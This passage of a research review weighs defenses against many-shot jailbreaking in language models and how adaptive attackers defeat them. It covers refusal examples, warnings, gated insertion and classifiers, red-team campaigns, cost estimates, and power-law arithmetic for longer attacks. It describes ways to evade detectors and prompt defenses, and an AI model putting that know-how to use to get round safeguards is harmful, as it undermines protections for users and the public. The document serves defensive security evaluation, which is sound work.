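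Anil and colleagues raise a more basic worry that many-shot attacks and ordinary in-context learning may rely on the same circuits, or groups of components inside the network, which would make it hard to block one without damaging the other. They mainly suspect induction heads, components that look for an earlier passage similar to the current one and copy what came next. An induction head would process a harmful request and its answer in much the same way as a comment and its label. Anil and colleagues worked out two ways induction heads could produce the power laws they measured, but left it to others to test whether real models work this way.

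Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the two abilities can be at least partly separated. Ackerman and Panickssery's training flattened the effect of harmful examples and left performance on the rule-finding task essentially unchanged. Anil and colleagues' training separated the abilities in the wrong direction. Examples of good behavior no longer made good answers more likely, while examples of bad behavior remained as effective as before. That may only be because the model already gave good answers without examples, which left no room for improvement. Neither result identifies the circuits involved, and both come from changing the model's weights.

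The concern also applies unequally to defenses that leave the weights alone. A classifier that blocks prompts doesn't affect the main model's ability to learn from examples, so users whose prompts it allows lose nothing. Activation steering, by contrast, disrupted normal use of the context when it was strong enough to matter. The available figures don't show that refusal examples distract better learners more on harmless prompts, though one might expect this because the examples work through in-context learning. ICD's five examples lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score by 0.7 points and the 30-billion-parameter version's by 0.5.

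Someone could fairly easily run the missing test by repeating Anil and colleagues' measurements of in-context learning on harmless tasks with CWD, ICD or SafeEnd in place and comparing the curves. If a defense raised only the intercept, honest users could make up for it with more examples, just as attackers can. If it lowered the exponent, the performance lost to the defense would grow with every example the user added. The test should also include a set like the moderator's and count refusals, wrong labels and misformatted answers separately, since a single accuracy score would combine all three.

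## Do the defenses hold when the attacker knows about them?

Most defenses do much worse against attacks designed specifically for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses and broke through most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. It didn't test ICD, SafeEnd or CWD, and the low attack success rates reported for SafeEnd and CWD come only from static tests. The classifiers that protect some commercial models have faced far more determined attackers. People still get past them, but doing so takes more time and money than it used to.

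### What a static test leaves out

In a static test, a defender can adjust a warning until a fixed set of attacks fails, but the warning may then stop only those attacks. In most uses of machine learning, a method that overfits this way still works on cases like the ones it has seen, but an attacker can keep looking for a different one. Nasr and colleagues say that when a defense stops almost every attack in a public benchmark, it often turns out to be one of the easiest to defeat with a new attack.

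Knowing how a defense works can help an attacker beat it. MELON, for example, protects AI agents from prompt injection by running the model twice, the second time without the user's real request, and comparing the actions from the two runs. In one test, an automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew fully how it worked. A fair test should therefore give the attacker a full description of the defense. This is realistic for SafeEnd and CWD because the exact text of both is public.

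Running a standard attack algorithm against the defended model is only a partial substitute for designing an attack to exploit the defense. Wei and colleagues ran GCG and AutoDAN with ICD's refusal examples in place. The algorithms adapted each prompt to the defended model, but nobody had redesigned them to exploit ICD. Nasr and colleagues criticize this common practice, especially when the algorithm gets little computing time.

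The test also needs to state the attacker's resources. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. This is standard in computer security, but it doesn't distinguish a defense that fails in a minute from one that fails after a week. A report that a defense held is just as hard to interpret unless it includes how many prompts or hours of skilled work the attackers used.

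Finally, an attack shouldn't count as successful just because the automated judge misclassifies its output. The judge is itself a model, so an attack optimized for its rating may produce text that it classifies as harmful but that wouldn't help anyone do harm. Nasr and colleagues ran into this problem and checked their successful attacks by hand.

Automated attacks alone may not be enough to test a defense. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defenses, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the participants, since a case counted as a success if any one of them solved it, but a company with a public product also faces many attackers.

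### Refusal examples and written warnings

In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024), Zheng and colleagues defeated ICD with an improved few-shot attack, the kind of attack it was meant to stop. Even in Wei and colleagues' own tests, the adaptive GCG attack succeeded 40% of the time on average against ICD with two refusal examples.

The paper that introduced SafeEnd doesn't include a comparable test. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see the model's weights and adjusts to its replies over several turns. They don't consider an attacker who knows that a refusal will follow the target request. Such an attacker would also know the exact wording of the refusal, which never changes. In their limitations section, Chen and colleagues call for future work with "more adaptive adversaries".

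CWD, too, was tested only against attacks that had not been adapted to it. Anil and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without the warning.

The nearest evidence for both comes from Prompt Sandwiching, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. It repeats the user's trusted request after any untrusted text to keep the model on task. Like SafeEnd and CWD's closing reminder, it relies on the defender's text coming last. On a benchmark of AI agents that use tools, static attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting, the delimiter defense that Bayoumi and colleagues tested on jailbreaks. An adaptive search raised the success rate above 95% for both. Competition participants found another 178 successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching and 265 on Spotlighting.

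Those tests involved prompt injection, which may be easier than getting a model to answer a harmful question. An injected instruction can ask for something ordinary, such as adding a person to a chat channel, so refusal training may not apply. But Nasr and colleagues got similar results on harmful requests with RPO, which adds defensive text that an algorithm has optimized against known jailbreaks. Two adaptive attacks succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these prompt defenses.

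None of this proves that SafeEnd or CWD would fail as badly. Goal prioritization held up fairly well on ChatGPT when Zhang, Yang and colleagues adapted an attack to it, but one adapted attack is a much weaker test than a search that continues until something works. SafeEnd's 4% and CWD's 2% are best treated as results for attackers who don't know about the defenses.

Methods that rewrite the prompt have had only slightly harder tests. Ackerman and Panickssery's test of marker cleaning is adaptive in one respect, because it uses invented speaker labels. But it picks those labels at random, while a real attacker could try many and keep the best. The main attacks tested against backtranslation were static.

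### An adaptive test of gated insertion

Zhang and colleagues tested their gated defense against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker alters the input to lower the detector's risk score while keeping the jailbreak effective. If the score is low enough, the prompt gets through without any benign examples. A somewhat higher score still avoids an outright refusal.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on Qwen3-VL-8B. The adaptive columns use the largest alteration allowed, a budget of 16. The last column shows the same attack on a version of the detector that Zhang and colleagues hardened against such alterations.

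| Attack | No defense | Examples in every prompt, static | Gated, static | Gated, adaptive | Hardened detector, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 57.7 | 38.1 | 25.6 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
| Text | 53.1 | 36.5 | 24.4 | 45.2 | 39.2 |
| Mixed | 58.5 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 51.4 | 44.7 |

The adaptive attack removed between two thirds and three quarters of the protection on this model. On the other four models, it removed 80 to 85% of the protection against image attacks. With the hardened detector, Qwen3-VL-8B still lost about half of its protection.

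Zhang and colleagues say that the defense degrades gracefully. For image attacks, the ASR rose steadily from 25.6% to 32.2%, 38.2%, 43.7% and 46.8% as the budget went from 0 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. But at a budget of 16, it was higher than both the static rate for inserting examples in every prompt and the 43.0% for plain ICD. This shows that much of the gate's advantage in the static test depended on attackers ignoring the detector. The two simpler defenses have no detector to fool, but they aren't necessarily safer, because they might do worse against attacks designed for them.

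The test is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tries the attacker needed or whether the attacker could see the detector's score. If the attack relied on the score, a service that hid it would be harder to break. But the attack targeted only the detector. The defense always inserts five benign examples, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set may work less well when the harmful demonstrations are very varied. In one illustration, the defense prevented a harmful answer when the demonstrations covered two categories of harm but not when they covered four. An attacker who targeted both the detector and the fixed set could probably do better than 46.8%.

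### Attacks on classifiers

Nasr and colleagues tested an automated attack against four small, general-purpose filters designed to detect prompt injection. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attack program received the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial service could withhold. Nasr and colleagues still consider such filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

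Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are larger, more specialized and much better tested. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, attacked several versions of them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the institutes found universal jailbreaks (methods that each work on many harmful questions), and Anthropic responded by changing the system's architecture and improving particular filters.

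Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's own campaigns against four versions of the system, which asked participants to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A vulnerability was rated high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight. An answer counted only if it met at least half as many points on a grading rubric as an unprotected model's answer, which ruled out vague or garbled replies.

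| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Methods that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

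Participants estimated that the four methods that fully defeated the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find. The one method that defeated the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and its only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

The trend is encouraging, but it rests on small counts. If the final system had been no better than the third, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even the oldest system would have gone that many attempts without a complete defeat about a third of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but each participant builds on earlier tries. The final system may well be the strongest, but its campaign was too short for the counts alone to establish that.

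Such a campaign can also miss universal jailbreaks. No participant found a method that worked on all eight questions against the third system. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Some attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the methods used against the older classifiers to ordinary science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier may therefore produce unreliable instructions. The difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

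Other developers have been through similar rounds of attack and repair. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and worked with the company to fix them. Computer Weekly, reporting on the institute's review of AI trends in December 2025, said that its testers had once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak but needed several hours a few model generations later. They could still bypass every system they tested.

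Results from 2026 are mixed. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In June, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the problem has since been addressed and that the model returned worldwide on July 1.

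Later that month, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That cost would discourage a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

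These sources don't give separate results for many-shot attacks. Attackers who could choose their own methods could presumably use harmful demonstrations, so a system that resisted these attackers probably has some protection against many-shot prompts. But most of this testing concerned weapons or cyberattacks, so it provides little evidence about whether harmful demonstrations could still get the same model to write insults or help with fraud.

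### Can a fixed defense keep up with a longer attack?

One general reason to expect prompt-based defenses to fail is that the attacker chooses the number of harmful demonstrations after the defender has settled on a warning or a few refusals. If the defense only raises the intercept of the power law, a long enough prompt overcomes it.

The attacker can also bring the intercept back down, since Anil and colleagues found that other jailbreak techniques lower it when combined with harmful demonstrations. Suppose that a defense multiplies the intercept C by g and that the added technique multiplies it by f, which is less than one. If the floor of the curve is zero, the number of demonstrations needed changes by a factor of

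(g·f)^(1/α)

Suppose that α = 0.5 and the defense doubles C, so the attacker needs four times as many demonstrations as before the defense. If the added technique lowers C by 30%, the attacker needs only about twice as many. If it halves C, the attacker needs the same number as before the defense.

SafeEnd's ASR stayed low up to 256 shots in a static test, which makes it look like an exception, but as with CWD, low success rates may hide an attack that is getting stronger. For example, a harmful answer might have a probability of one in a million at 32 shots, and its negative log-probability might follow a power law in the number of shots, with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor. Its probability would still be only 0.8% at 256 shots, which a test with a hundred or so requests could easily miss, but it would reach 18% at 2,048 shots. At about 125 tokens each, 2,048 demonstrations would fill roughly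 a quarter of a one-million-token context window.

The published success rates don't show whether SafeEnd, CWD or ICD changes the exponent or the floor, or only raises the intercept. Even a proven change in the exponent would show protection only against an attacker who adds more demonstrations. The adaptive attack on Prompt Sandwiching worked by changing the wording of the prompt, and SafeEnd's flat curve doesn't show that it would resist such an attack.

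Gating counters longer attacks differently, because the defender's response can grow with the apparent risk. The software could insert more refusals for longer attacks, although Zhang and colleagues' version always inserts five. Refusing outright is simpler and works at any length if the detector recognizes the attack. Longer attacks can also be easier to detect. Suppose the detector scores a prompt in pieces of about five demonstrations and has a 5% chance of recognizing each piece. If those chances are independent, it catches 40% of attacks with 50 demonstrations and 88% of attacks with 205.

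The detector's misses won't be independent if the attacker has found a style that it consistently misses. The adaptive test of gated insertion shows how much less effective a weak detector can become in this case. The attacker still has the advantage of moving second, but gating makes the detector the main target. That is an improvement if the detector is hard to fool and its developers keep updating it, because a longer prompt no longer guarantees success.

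The defender can also make repeated attempts expensive by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. If each failed attempt leads to a closed account with probability b, the attacker also needs an average of

1 + b(1 − p)/p

accounts. With p = 2%, the ASR reported for CWD, and b = 50%, that comes to 50 attempts and about 25 accounts. Without monitoring, one account would be enough. The attempts may not really be independent, since some target requests may fail every time, but the example shows how monitoring can make a modest defense much more expensive to beat.

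Monitoring works best when attackers have to test their attacks on the real service. Anyone can rebuild SafeEnd or CWD with an open-weight model and look for an attack without risking an account, although the attack might not carry over to a different model. A private classifier is harder to copy. Closing accounts automatically would also be a serious problem for honest users whose work resembles an attack. A content moderator whose prompts trigger the detector every day could lose access long before a careful attacker did, so an operator would need a person to review flagged accounts before closing them.
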